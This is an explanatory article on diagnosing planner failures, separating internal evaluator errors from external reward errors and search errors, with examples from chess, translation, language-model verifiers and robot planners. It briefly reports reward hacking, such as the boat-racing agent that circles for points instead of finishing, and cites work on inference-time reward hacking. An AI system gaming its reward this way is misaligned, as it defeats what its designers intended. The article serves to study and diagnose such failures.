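# Errors in a Learned Planner's Internal Evaluator and Errors in Its External Reward: How to Tell Them Apart

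## What the internal evaluator and the external reward are

A planner is a system that compares possible courses of action before it chooses one. A chess program that looks several moves ahead is a planner. So is a language model that writes a hundred solutions to a problem and submits the one that a second model scores highest. In a learned planner, training produces some or all of the parts, such as the scoring of options or the search itself.

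A learned planner's internal evaluator ranks its options while it is deciding what to do. The external reward is the score developers use to train the planner or grade its behaviour. When the planner acts badly, the evaluator may have predicted the reward wrongly, or the reward may have favoured the wrong behaviour. A chess program that needlessly loses its queen and a racing agent that collects points without finishing the race can look equally foolish, but a more accurate evaluator would help only the chess program. AI safety researchers often call a similar distinction inner and outer alignment, though they disagree about what those terms cover.

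### The parts of a planner

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, drew a game tree small enough to work by hand. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so the tree ends in nine positions. A rough formula gives each position a number, higher when the position is better for White. Black will pick the reply with the lowest number, so each White move is worth only the lowest of its three numbers. The three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

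That tree has everything a planner needs. The options are White's three moves, and the model of their consequences is the rules of chess, which determine the position that follows each move. The evaluator is the formula that scores the leaves, the positions where the tree stops. A backup rule combines the leaf scores into a score for each move at the root, here by taking the minimum over Black's replies. The planner then chooses the highest-scoring move. In other planners, the model may be learned, and the backup rule may average scores where Shannon's takes the minimum. A language model that picks among finished answers has almost no tree.

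A planner can also fail even when its scores are correct. It makes a search error when it never generates a strong move, or drops the branch that leads to one, though the evaluator would have scored that move above the one it chose.

A chess program needs an evaluator because it can't, in practice, follow every line to the end of the game and read off the result. Shannon calculated that with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120 variations. At one variation per microsecond, choosing the opening move would take more than 10^90 years, so the program has to stop early and estimate the result. Shannon's formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available.

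Some games have a rule that evaluates every position exactly, so no estimate is needed. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, one can write the pile sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. This rule is an evaluator with no error, and Shannon mentions a machine that already used it to play Nim perfectly. He doubted that anybody would ever find an equivalent rule for chess.

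### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, has standard terms for what an evaluator is estimating. A reward r is a number that arrives after a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. In chess the natural reward is zero until the game ends and then +1, 0 or −1, so the undiscounted return is the result of the game. The value of a position is the expected return from it, and a value function assigns each position its value.

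A value function is always specific to a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions. For example, a chess position that a grandmaster would win may be worth little to a beginner. This matters when a planner uses a value function trained for a different policy.

The return also splits neatly at any step: it equals the next reward plus γ times the return from there on. A planner can therefore add up rewards as far as it can see and put an estimate in place of the rest. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, built such a planner for Atari games. For each sequence of d actions it computes

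r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(d−1)·r_(d−1) + γ^d·V(leaf)

and then takes the first action of the best sequence. The game emulator itself served as the model, so every reward in the sum was exact. Only the last term could be wrong.

A planner can also need an evaluator even when it can reach the end, because a finished solution to a mathematics problem, unlike a finished chess game, doesn't show whether it succeeded. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) represents language-model reasoning as a tree in which each action adds one reasoning step. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer reached by valid steps and 0 otherwise. The value of a partial solution is 1 if some continuation reaches that reward. A separate network estimates the probability that the value is 1, and the search has to rely on this estimate alone because the reward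 is unavailable until after the answer is submitted. The true value assumes the best possible continuation, which the language model might almost never write, so it can be higher than the expected return under the model's own policy.

### Three scores for every option

Each option a planner might choose has three numbers associated with it. V is the evaluator's estimate. R is the expected return under the external reward if the planner took the option and carried on from there. U is the option's worth under the intended objective, which is what the designers meant the reward to measure. Evaluator error is a difference between V and R. Reward error is a difference between how R and U rank outcomes.

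V is a forecast of R, so the two numbers should agree, at least after a change of units (Shannon's formula counts in pawns, while the game is scored in wins). U seldom has units, and often we can say only which of two outcomes the designers would prefer. A choice depends only on how the options are ranked, so an evaluator that overrates every option by five points still picks the right one.

Some invented numbers show how the errors combine.

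| Option | V (estimate) | R (return) | U (intended worth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The planner chooses A, which has the highest V. If engineers perfect the evaluator, so that V equals R, the planner switches to B. Its return rises from 3 to 8, but its intended worth falls from 3 to 2, so fixing a real fault has made the behaviour worse. If they correct only the reward and the evaluator keeps its old scores, the planner still chooses A. It chooses C only when both the evaluator and the reward are correct.

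Chess gives a simple example of evaluator error. Suppose White's queen captures Black's queen, and Black is about to recapture. If the search stops between the two captures, Shannon's formula scores White a full queen ahead, about nine points, even though the exchange is even. The program has the correct rules and the correct goal, which is to win, but its forecast is wrong. Shannon proposed correcting this evaluator error by applying the formula only to quiet positions and following exchanges move by move until they finish.

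The familiar example of reward error comes from a racing video game, in which an agent achieved a high score without completing the course (Clark and Amodei, 2016). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites it as an example of a misspecified reward. The designers wanted the agent to race, but the reward counted points. An evaluator that forecast those points perfectly would have led to the same behaviour.

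### The role decides, whatever the network

The same formula can serve as an evaluator or as a reward. In Shannon's program, the count of pieces is an evaluator, so when it overrates a position, the error is an evaluator error. If someone instead trains a program by rewarding it for each piece it captures, the count becomes the reward, and a program that learns to win pieces while losing games shows a reward error.

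So the classification goes by role. What ranks options at decision time is the evaluator. What trains or grades is the reward.

The rule is needed for language models because their developers routinely use one network for both jobs. A verifier is a model or program that scores candidate answers, reasoning steps or actions, and a process reward model is a verifier trained to score each step of a chain of reasoning. The simplest way to plan with a verifier is best-of-N, which samples N candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies best-of-N as search at inference time rather than training, although both look for outputs with high reward. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides the uses of process reward models into the same two groups, guiding computation when the language model answers and supplying reward for reinforcement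 learning. Despite its name, a process reward model that picks among candidates is working as an evaluator.

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses one network as both the internal evaluator and part of the external reward. The network learns to tell the steps of known correct solutions from the steps that the language model currently writes, and its output is converted into a score for each step. During training, the language model learns from a weighted mix of these step scores and a right-or-wrong mark on the final answer. After training, the same network guides the search. In one version, the search gives each complete solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer, and picks the answer with the highest total.

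Suppose this network overrates a convincing but invalid step. During training, this is a reward error, because the language model learns to write the step. At test time, the same flaw is an evaluator error, because the search prefers answers containing the step while the benchmark's answer key determines the grade. The distinction matters a lot in practice. Engineers can change the next answer by replacing the verifier at test time, but replacing the reward after training has no effect until they retrain the policy, which the old reward has already shaped.

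In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized against a proxy reward, a network trained to predict preferences, and checked the results against a gold reward, a larger network that stood in for human judges. The proxy acts as the evaluator in best-of-N, where it ranks finished candidates, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, where it trains the policy. The paper also notes that this set-up leaves out the mismatch between the labels human judges give and what the humans intend. R can therefore still differ from U when R is taken to be the judges' labels.

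### What selection does to any imperfect score

When a planner selects plans by any imperfect score, the score overestimates how well the selected plans will do, even if it is right on average. Overestimation alone therefore isn't enough to identify a faulty score.

Suppose a candidate has true quality q and score s = q + e, where e is an error. Suppose also that q and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of N standard normal draws averages 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. Multiplying by 1.41 gives expected top scores of 2.18, 3.55 and 4.58.

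On average, half of the winning candidate's total is quality and half is error, because the two have the same distribution and count equally in the sum.

| Candidates | Expected top score | Expected true quality of the winner | Expected quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As N increases, the gap between the value the internal evaluator predicts and the external reward the planner receives more than doubles, from 1.09 to 2.29, but the planner performs better with each increase. Someone who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that more search makes the planner worse.

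Gao and colleagues give the general version for normal variables. The expected quality at a given score is

E[q | s] = E[q] + (s − E[q] − E[e]) · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. If the error's standard deviation is 2, it falls to one fifth. For the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, the expected score then rises from 3.55 to 5.61, while the expected quality falls from 1.77 to 1.12.

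Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their simplest example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the choice is right 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. (These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The 0.54 had originally been given as 0.22 because of a simulation error.) Disappointment is a poor measure of harm because it is largest when the options are equal and no choice can be a bad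 one.

This effect still misleads researchers who evaluate decision systems. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decision-making from *Management Science*, the journal that had published the paper on the optimizer's curse. All but two of the papers evaluated a policy with a method that inflates its benefits in this way.

So far quality has kept rising, but that depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the score is exact for 99 candidates in 100 and ten points too high for the remaining one. With 10 candidates, there is usually no overscored candidate, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.4. With 100 candidates, there usually is one, and it wins whatever its quality, so the expected quality drops to about 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, around ten are overscored. They all have the same ten-point bonus, so the planner again chooses among them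 by quality, and the expected quality rises to about 1.5.

The recovery happens only because the bonus has a ceiling. Without one, if errors are heavy-tailed, the candidate with the largest error tends to win among the many with unusually large errors. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so a very high score is more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality plus a moderate error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent, error is heavy-tailed, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of accepted candidates returns to the average of unselected ones as the planner's score threshold rises without limit. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They also prove that if the error's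 tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without bound.

It is uncertain whether the errors in real scores are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case, which suggests but doesn't establish that the errors are light-tailed. They also think that real errors are probably not independent of quality. This seems the larger worry, because selecting for high scores can then do worse on average than picking at random. With independent errors, it can at worst do no better than random.

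Searching more leaves of a game tree can make a planner choose worse moves, even when each leaf estimate is unbiased. Hallak and colleagues model an evaluator that is accurate in positions its training visited often and noisy elsewhere. Suppose a familiar move leads to leaves worth 1, with estimation errors of standard deviation 0.1, and an unfamiliar move leads to leaves worth 0, with errors of standard deviation 1. If the planner evaluates one leaf behind each move, it prefers the worse move about 16% of the time. If it evaluates 100 leaves behind each and scores each move by its highest estimate, the familiar move scores about 1.25 and the unfamiliar one about 2.51, so the planner chooses the worse move nearly every time.

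*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways true reward can change as N grows in best-of-N. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The ten-point bonus gives a fifth pattern, in which true reward rises, falls and rises again. Gao and colleagues measured gold scores that rose and then fell, a pattern that independent normal errors can't produce.

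The same arithmetic describes an evaluator that mispredicts the reward when s is V and q is R, and a reward that mismeasures what the designers want when s is R and q is U. If a team raises N from 10 to 1,000 and its verifier's top score climbs from 2.18 to 4.58 while human readers find the answers only modestly better, the team has learned that some score in the chain is imperfect. But the gap would look the same whether the verifier was overrating answers that the answer key would reject or the answer key was accepting answers that the readers are right to dislike.

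## Comparing the chosen plan with a better one

The easiest way to find the fault behind a bad decision is to compare the plan the planner chose, A, with another plan, B, that the engineers know is better, perhaps because a human expert carried it out. The engineers score both plans with the internal evaluator, then work out how much external reward each one earns.

- If the evaluator scores B above A, the fault is in the search. The planner would have taken B over A if it had considered B.
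- If the evaluator scores A at least as high as B, but B earns more reward, the fault is in the evaluator.
- If A earns at least as much reward as B, the fault is in the reward, because the engineers know that B is better.

This reference-plan test requires no retraining, only the evaluator's score and the return for both the chosen plan, A, and the better plan, B. Both the scores and the returns should be compared, even when the scores seem to settle the matter. Sometimes the evaluator scores B above A, but A earns more reward. In that case both the search and the reward are at fault, and the evaluator ranks B first only because it mispredicts the reward. A better search would help for now, but further training on that reward could undo the gain.

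Andrew Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls the evaluator's half of this comparison the Optimization Verification test. In one example, a speech recognizer receives a recording of "I love machine learning" and outputs "I love robots". A formula scores any transcript against the recording, but a 50,000-word vocabulary allows too many sentences to score them all, so the program uses an approximate search to look for a high-scoring one. Ng compares the formula's scores for the correct transcript and the program's output. If the correct transcript scores higher, the search missed it, and a wider search might help. If it scores lower or ties, the scoring formula needs improvement. The reference answer only has to be better than the program's, not the best possible.

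### Ng's helicopter

Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, uses similar reasoning to debug a program that flies a helicopter. The engineers build a simulator and choose a cost function, J = ‖x − x_desired‖², the squared distance between where the helicopter is and where it should be. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a controller in the simulator to get the lowest cost it can.

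Suppose that controller flies much worse than a human pilot. The simulator, the cost function or the algorithm could be responsible, and Ng, in *MachineLearning-Lecture19*, warns that a team can easily spend a year or two improving the wrong one. The checks go in this order:

1. Fly the learned controller in the simulator. If it flies well there and badly in the air, the simulator is the problem.
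2. If it flies badly in the simulator too, add up the cost over the human pilot's flights and over the controller's flights. If the human's cost is lower, the algorithm has failed to minimize the cost, and the algorithm needs the work.
3. If the controller's cost is as low as the human's or lower, and it still flies worse, the cost function is wrong.

The simulator check comes first because if a controller flies well in simulation, the cost function and the algorithm can produce good flying there. A student at the lecture suggested that the helicopter's hardware might also distort the controller's commands. Ng had seen this on other robots but couldn't think of a good test for it, so the simulator check detects any mismatch between the simulated helicopter and the real one.

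Comparing R(A) with R(B) distinguishes faults in the cost function from faults in the learning algorithm as a whole, but it does not isolate the evaluator. Ng's possible repairs to the algorithm include dividing the helicopter's states more finely and changing the value function's features. If the human's cost is lower, the controller could have flown better by its own cost function, but we don't know whether its value function misjudged the good manoeuvres or the algorithm never tried them. To find out, the engineers would also have to score both flights with the value function.

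The test also depends on having an excellent pilot, but where no human expert exists, another program can supply the reference. In another version of *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng considers a spam filter that misclassifies 2% of spam and 2% of genuine mail. Users prefer a rival filter, built with a different learning method, that misclassifies 10% of spam but only 0.01% of genuine mail. The engineers want to keep their own filter because it needs less computation. To find out what is wrong with it, they can score the rival's parameters with the objective their own filter was supposed to maximize. If the rival's parameters score higher, their optimizer failed to find the maximum. Otherwise the objective is at fault, because it doesn't favor the filter that users prefer.

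For the boat-racing agent of the previous section, the reward comparison is enough to locate the error in the reward. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored on average 20% more than human players. If A is the circling and B is a human's race, then R(A) is greater than R(B), and better search or forecasts could not have made racing score higher than circling.

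### Four cases in numbers

As before, V is the evaluator's score, R the return and U the intended worth.

| Fault | Plan A (V, R, U) | Plan B (V, R, U) | Higher V | Higher R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | (5, 2, 2) | (8, 8, 8) | B | B |
| Evaluator | (9, 2, 2) | (5, 8, 8) | A | B |
| Reward | (9, 9, 1) | (6, 6, 8) | A | A |
| Evaluator and reward | (9, 6, 3) | (5, 5, 8) | A | A |

When only the reward is wrong, the evaluator predicts both returns exactly, so improving the evaluator can't change the choice. When both are wrong, the test gives the same result. It detects the reward error but misses the evaluator error, because V and R rank A and B in the same order. The evaluator error affects the choice only when we add a third plan, C, with scores (4, 9, 0). The evaluator ranks C last of the three, but C earns the highest reward and is worthless by the designers' standard.

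Now suppose the engineers notice that A promised 9 and returned 6, and they repair the evaluator so that V equals R everywhere. The planner moves from A to C, and the intended worth of its choice falls from 3 to 0. We can see why by splitting the loss at C:

U(B) − U(A) = [U(B) − U(C)] + [U(C) − U(A)]

5 = 8 − 3

The first bracket is what the designers lose when a planner maximizes this reward perfectly. The second is what they lose because the planner fails to maximize it. Here the second is −3, so the evaluator error reduces the designers' loss from 8 points to 5.

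The second bracket still lumps search errors together with evaluator errors. They come apart if we add D, the plan that the evaluator would score highest if the planner could examine everything:

U(B) − U(A) = [U(B) − U(C)] + [U(C) − U(D)] + [U(D) − U(A)]

The three brackets now measure how much of the loss comes from the reward, the evaluator and the search, in that order. In the table's search case, C and D are both B, so the whole loss of 6 falls in the last bracket. In the evaluator case, C is B and D is A, so the loss falls in the middle bracket. Any bracket can be negative, so any of the three faults can hide another. Designers who can't put numbers on U can still use the signs of the differences. If they judge C worse than A, they know that perfecting the evaluator alone would do harm.

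C and D are usually hard to find, because finding them means searching a vast space completely. Translation researchers managed it for D.

### Translation programs that depended on weak search

A neural translation program assigns a probability to every translation of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the source sentence and the words before it. It is supposed to output the most probable translation. There are far too many translations to check them all, so programs commonly use beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the n most probable beginnings at each step.

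Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a search method that is guaranteed to return the model's highest-scoring translation. Each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation's score can only fall as it grows. Their program can therefore drop any partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far, starting with beam search's answer. They ran it on 2,169 sentences of English news with an English-to-German model and measured quality with BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a human translation.

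| Search method | Sentences where it missed the model's best | Empty outputs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (keeps one beginning) | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search (keeps ten) | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences. For about half of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty. Keeping 100 partial translations hardly helped, as the search still missed the highest-scoring translation 53.6% of the time. For source sentences longer than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), the empty translation almost always scored highest.

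Even when Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still less than half as long as the source. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 against beam search's 37.0, on the roughly half of the test set where the slower exact search was practical. So the model ranked translations of the right length reasonably well but made serious errors when comparing long translations with short ones.

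Here weak search hid a flaw in the objective, because the model's probability is the score that the search optimizes, whereas in the worked example an evaluator error hid a reward error. The practical danger is the same. A team that counted search errors and set out to eliminate them would have turned a usable translator into one that usually produced empty output.

A reference-plan test had already missed this problem. In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017) took translations that a stronger system had found and scored them with a weaker one. The weaker system scored the stronger system's candidate above its own choice in only 2.5% of cases, and they concluded that the search was good enough. The systems and languages differed from those in the 2019 work, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But all of their references came from beam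 search, which is unlikely to propose an empty translation, so the test was unlikely to include the candidates that would have exposed the problem. If B outscores A, the search has certainly missed a higher-scoring plan, but it may have missed one even if B doesn't outscore A.

Later models had the same weakness. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found that the highest-scoring output was empty for 57.7% of sentences given to a Chinese–English translation model and 70.7% of prompts given to LLaMA-7B, a general language model. The rates were lower, at 16% and 7.7%, for two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions.

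They also argue that this can happen even when every probability is correct. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 good abstracts, all equally likely, but a small fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten equally likely bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2^100 and each bad output a probability of ε/10. Each bad output is therefore more probable than any single good abstract unless ε is below about 8 × 10^−30. If one training example in a trillion is bad, sampling from the model gives a bad output one time in a trillion, while an exact search for the most probable output gives one every time. If that is right, better probability estimates wouldn't fix the problem, because the mistake is searching for the single most probable text.

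Weak optimization can hide a bad reward in reinforcement learning too. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on four tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, varying factors such as network size and training length. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, so someone who tested only the weaker agents could have missed the flaw.

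### Robot planners and the choice of reference

The most thorough use of the test so far is in *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied planners that choose a robot's actions using a world model, a network that predicts what a camera would show after a sequence of actions. These planners score each sequence by the distance between the predicted final image and an image of the goal. In each of 30 rounds, the search draws 300 sequences, keeps the ten with the smallest distances, and draws the next round's sequences near those, for a total of 9,000 candidates.

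The researchers obtained reference plans by taking a stretch of a recorded demonstration and making its final frame the goal, so the recorded actions were a known solution. In PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, one planner failed on 20 of 64 tasks. In 17 of those failures, the known solution had a lower cost than all 900 candidates the researchers had recorded, so the fault lay in the search. They then executed all 900 candidates for each task. None succeeded in the 17 search failures, and at least one succeeded in each of the other three, as the labels implied.

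On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. Either the world model's predictions or the use of distance from the goal image as the standard could have been at fault, so Jia and colleagues measured the same distance for the images the simulator actually reached. With these real outcomes, a success scored better than a failure 94% of the time, compared with 54% for predicted outcomes, which is barely better than chance. The distance measured on real outcomes serves as R here, and it was sound, so the error was in the evaluator's predictions.

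Each label applies only to the reference and candidates used to assign it. A search label means that the planner would have chosen the known solution if it had found it, but a longer search might still not find it. A scoring label doesn't rule out that another good plan would have outscored A. Jia and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other successful plans as references. The label stayed the same in all 20 PushT failures and in 49 of 50 on Metaworld. It was somewhat less stable when they ran the PushT models at reduced numerical precision, staying the same in 170 of 187 cases.

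A planner that searches hard also makes its evaluator look worse in this test, because selection inflates A's score but not B's. If A is chosen from 9,000 equally bad candidates whose scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, its score is about 3.8 too high, so B needs a real advantage of about that size to outscore A half the time. Jia and colleagues prove a more cautious bound for errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. With 9,000 fixed candidates, it guarantees that B outscores A 95% of the time once B's advantage is about ten times the scale of the errors. An evaluator can therefore score the chosen plan above a better one and still rank ordinary plans quite well.

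The reference may also be unlike the plans the evaluator was trained on. A value function trained only on a program's own games may be unreliable in positions that a human expert would aim for. If it scores the expert's plan too low, that is an evaluator error, but it may do little to explain why the planner chose A over the alternatives it usually considers.

Unfamiliar input can make an evaluator much less accurate, as experiments in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) show. Singh trained a network on real camera frames to estimate how many steps separate a frame from a goal, then applied it to frames imagined by a world model. The average error barely changed with one world model, from 12.5 steps to 12.9, but rose from 10.4 to 18.0 with a less accurate one. If engineers scored A from imagined frames and B from a recording of the expert, the two scores could differ greatly in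 reliability. They should pass B's actions through the same world model as A's, as Jia and colleagues did.

Another precaution is to keep B close to A. For checking rewards, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends taking a trajectory with some bad behaviour and changing only what is needed to remove it. The same edit works for an evaluator, and it keeps the plan close to situations the planner was trained on. The edited plan can also serve as the reference when no expert's plan exists. But some tasks are too hard for anyone to say what a better plan would be, so the test can't be used on them.

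### From one pair to many

Comparing one pair of plans can explain one failure, but it is weak evidence about what usually goes wrong. If failures are independent and the only pair compared points to the search, the 95% confidence interval for the share of failures due to search is 2.5% to 100%. On PushT, where 17 of 20 pairs pointed to the search, the interval is 62% to 97%.

Ng advises running the comparison on every error in a development set and counting how many come from the scoring function and how many from the search. If 95% come from the scoring function, even a perfect search would eliminate only about 5% of the errors. The counts apply only to the conditions in which the engineers collected them. When Jia and colleagues placed the PushT goals twice as far away, half of one planner's failures became scoring failures.

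Engineers can collect pairs automatically. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) describes a training method that runs the planner after each round of training, executes its plans in a simulator, and matches each failure with an expert trajectory that has the same start and goal. The method trains a new cost function on these pairs. It leaves that function out of the planner while collecting them, so that the function doesn't filter out the failures. For diagnosis, engineers should run the planner with all its usual parts and keep the test pairs out of training.

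Comparing whole rankings can reveal differences that the top output hides. Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, point out that two translation models may both score the empty string highest, while one ranks good translations just below it and the other ranks bad ones there. Judged only by their top outputs, the models would seem equally faulty. Yan and colleagues extended exact search to find each model's ten highest-scoring translations, then compared the model's ranking with a ranking by quality. Strong models of the time ranked these ten about as well as chance would. An engineer can therefore learn more from a few references from just below the top than from another expert translation.

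All of these counts start from failures, so they miss the new errors that a better search could introduce. Ng's 5% is a limit on how many present errors a better search could remove, but Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search also introduced a great many new ones in translation. It therefore makes sense to test successes too, by comparing each good plan with an obviously bad one. In their system, scoring the empty string alongside each beam-search output would have revealed the problem in at least 51.8% of sentences, with one extra score per sentence and no exact search. However, somebody has to think of trying the empty string.

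Researchers can run the same check on the reward before training a planner. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compared two imaginary trips. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. Of nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, seven gave the crash the higher total. A single wrongly ordered pair proves that a reward is flawed without showing how serious the flaw is, but a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked is plainly dangerous.

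## Changing how much the planner searches

When nobody can supply a better plan for comparison, engineers can still learn a lot by changing the search budget, which is how much the planner may examine before it acts. The budget may be the number of moves it looks ahead, positions it visits or candidates it samples. The engineers keep the evaluator, reward, backup rule and test problems fixed, run the planner at several budgets, and plot the return R and the intended worth U of the plans it chooses.

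Two inferences follow from the definitions alone. If R and U move in opposite directions as the budget rises, the reward has an error, because it and the designers rank the plans from the two budgets in opposite orders. If R falls as the budget rises, the planner has an internal fault, because a flawed reward can't by itself make a planner worse at earning that reward. In both cases, there may also be a second fault.

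Sampling more candidates brings the planner closer to the plan its evaluator scores highest, but doesn't change the candidates' scores. Looking further ahead does change them, because it replaces earlier estimates with actual rewards and estimates from later positions. Most of the research on the test concerns looking further ahead.

Changing the search budget can easily change something else by accident. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, studied a program that finds paths across maps from commercial computer games. The program looks d steps ahead and searches again only after taking d steps. Raising d therefore makes searches deeper but less frequent, which is part of the reason shallow settings sometimes did better. A plot of path quality against d would show the combined effect of both changes.

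### What to expect when the model is exact

Suppose the planner knows exactly what each action leads to, examines every sequence of H actions, and adds the evaluator's score for the final position. Suppose also that this score is never wrong by more than ε. Discounting multiplies the error by γ^H by the time it reaches the root. At worst, the evaluator overrates the end of a bad plan by ε and underrates the end of the best plan by ε, so the planner gives up 2γ^H·ε. If it carries out all H actions and then plans again, it can lose the same amount in the next round, discounted by a further γ^H, and so on. The total is at most

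2γ^H·ε / (1 − γ^H)

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), which combined this kind of planning with learned value functions for simulated robots, gives this formula.

A reward error behaves differently. If the reward for each step differs from the step's intended worth by at most δ, then any plan's return differs from its intended worth by at most δ/(1 − γ). The planner can overrate the plan it picks by that much and underrate the best plan by that much, so perfect maximization of the reward can cost

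2δ / (1 − γ)

The depth H doesn't appear. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) derives a term of the same form for a planner that uses an inaccurate cost function. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

| Depth H | Evaluator error, carrying out the whole plan | Evaluator error, replanning every step | Reward error |
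|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.88 | 11.8 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 2.43 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The third column is there because most planners carry out only the first action and then plan again. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* applies its formula to these planners too, but their loss can exceed the formula's limit. For example, suppose a planner can collect a prize worth 16 now or later, and nothing else has any value. The evaluator overrates the position just after the prize by 1 and underrates the position one step later by 1. With H = 2, collecting now scores 16 − 0.81 = 15.19, while waiting one step and then collecting scores 14.4 + 0.81 = 15.21, so the planner waits. It faces the same comparison at every step and never collects the prize. It therefore loses 16, although the formula gives a limit of 8.5.

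We can get a safe bound for replanning by treating all but the first step of lookahead as improving the evaluator. H − 1 steps of exact lookahead reduce the evaluator's maximum error from ε to γ^(H−1)·ε, and substituting this into the one-step formula gives 2γ^H·ε/(1 − γ). This bound also approaches zero as depth increases, but more slowly.

All of these are worst-case bounds, so a particular planner may lose less. An evaluator with ε = 1 may cause no loss if its errors never change which plan ranks first. But a reward error can easily cause a loss close to its bound. Suppose one routine earns a reward of 1.00 per step and has an intended value of 0.95, while another earns 0.99 and has an intended value of 1.04. Over an endless run, their discounted returns are 10.0 and 9.9, so the planner chooses the first and loses 0.9 in total intended value. More search doesn't reduce this loss, because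 it makes the planner choose the first routine more reliably.

If searching deeper improves return, the bounds suggest that the evaluator was probably part of the problem. In one experiment in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, a simulated humanoid had to get up from the floor. With a short horizon and no value function, the planner soon had it sitting up but couldn't find the sequence of actions needed to stand. With a learned value function and the same horizon, the humanoid stood up consistently. Deeper search and a better evaluator can each compensate for a lack of the other. When return rises with depth, improving the evaluator might therefore achieve the same return with less computation than searching deeper.

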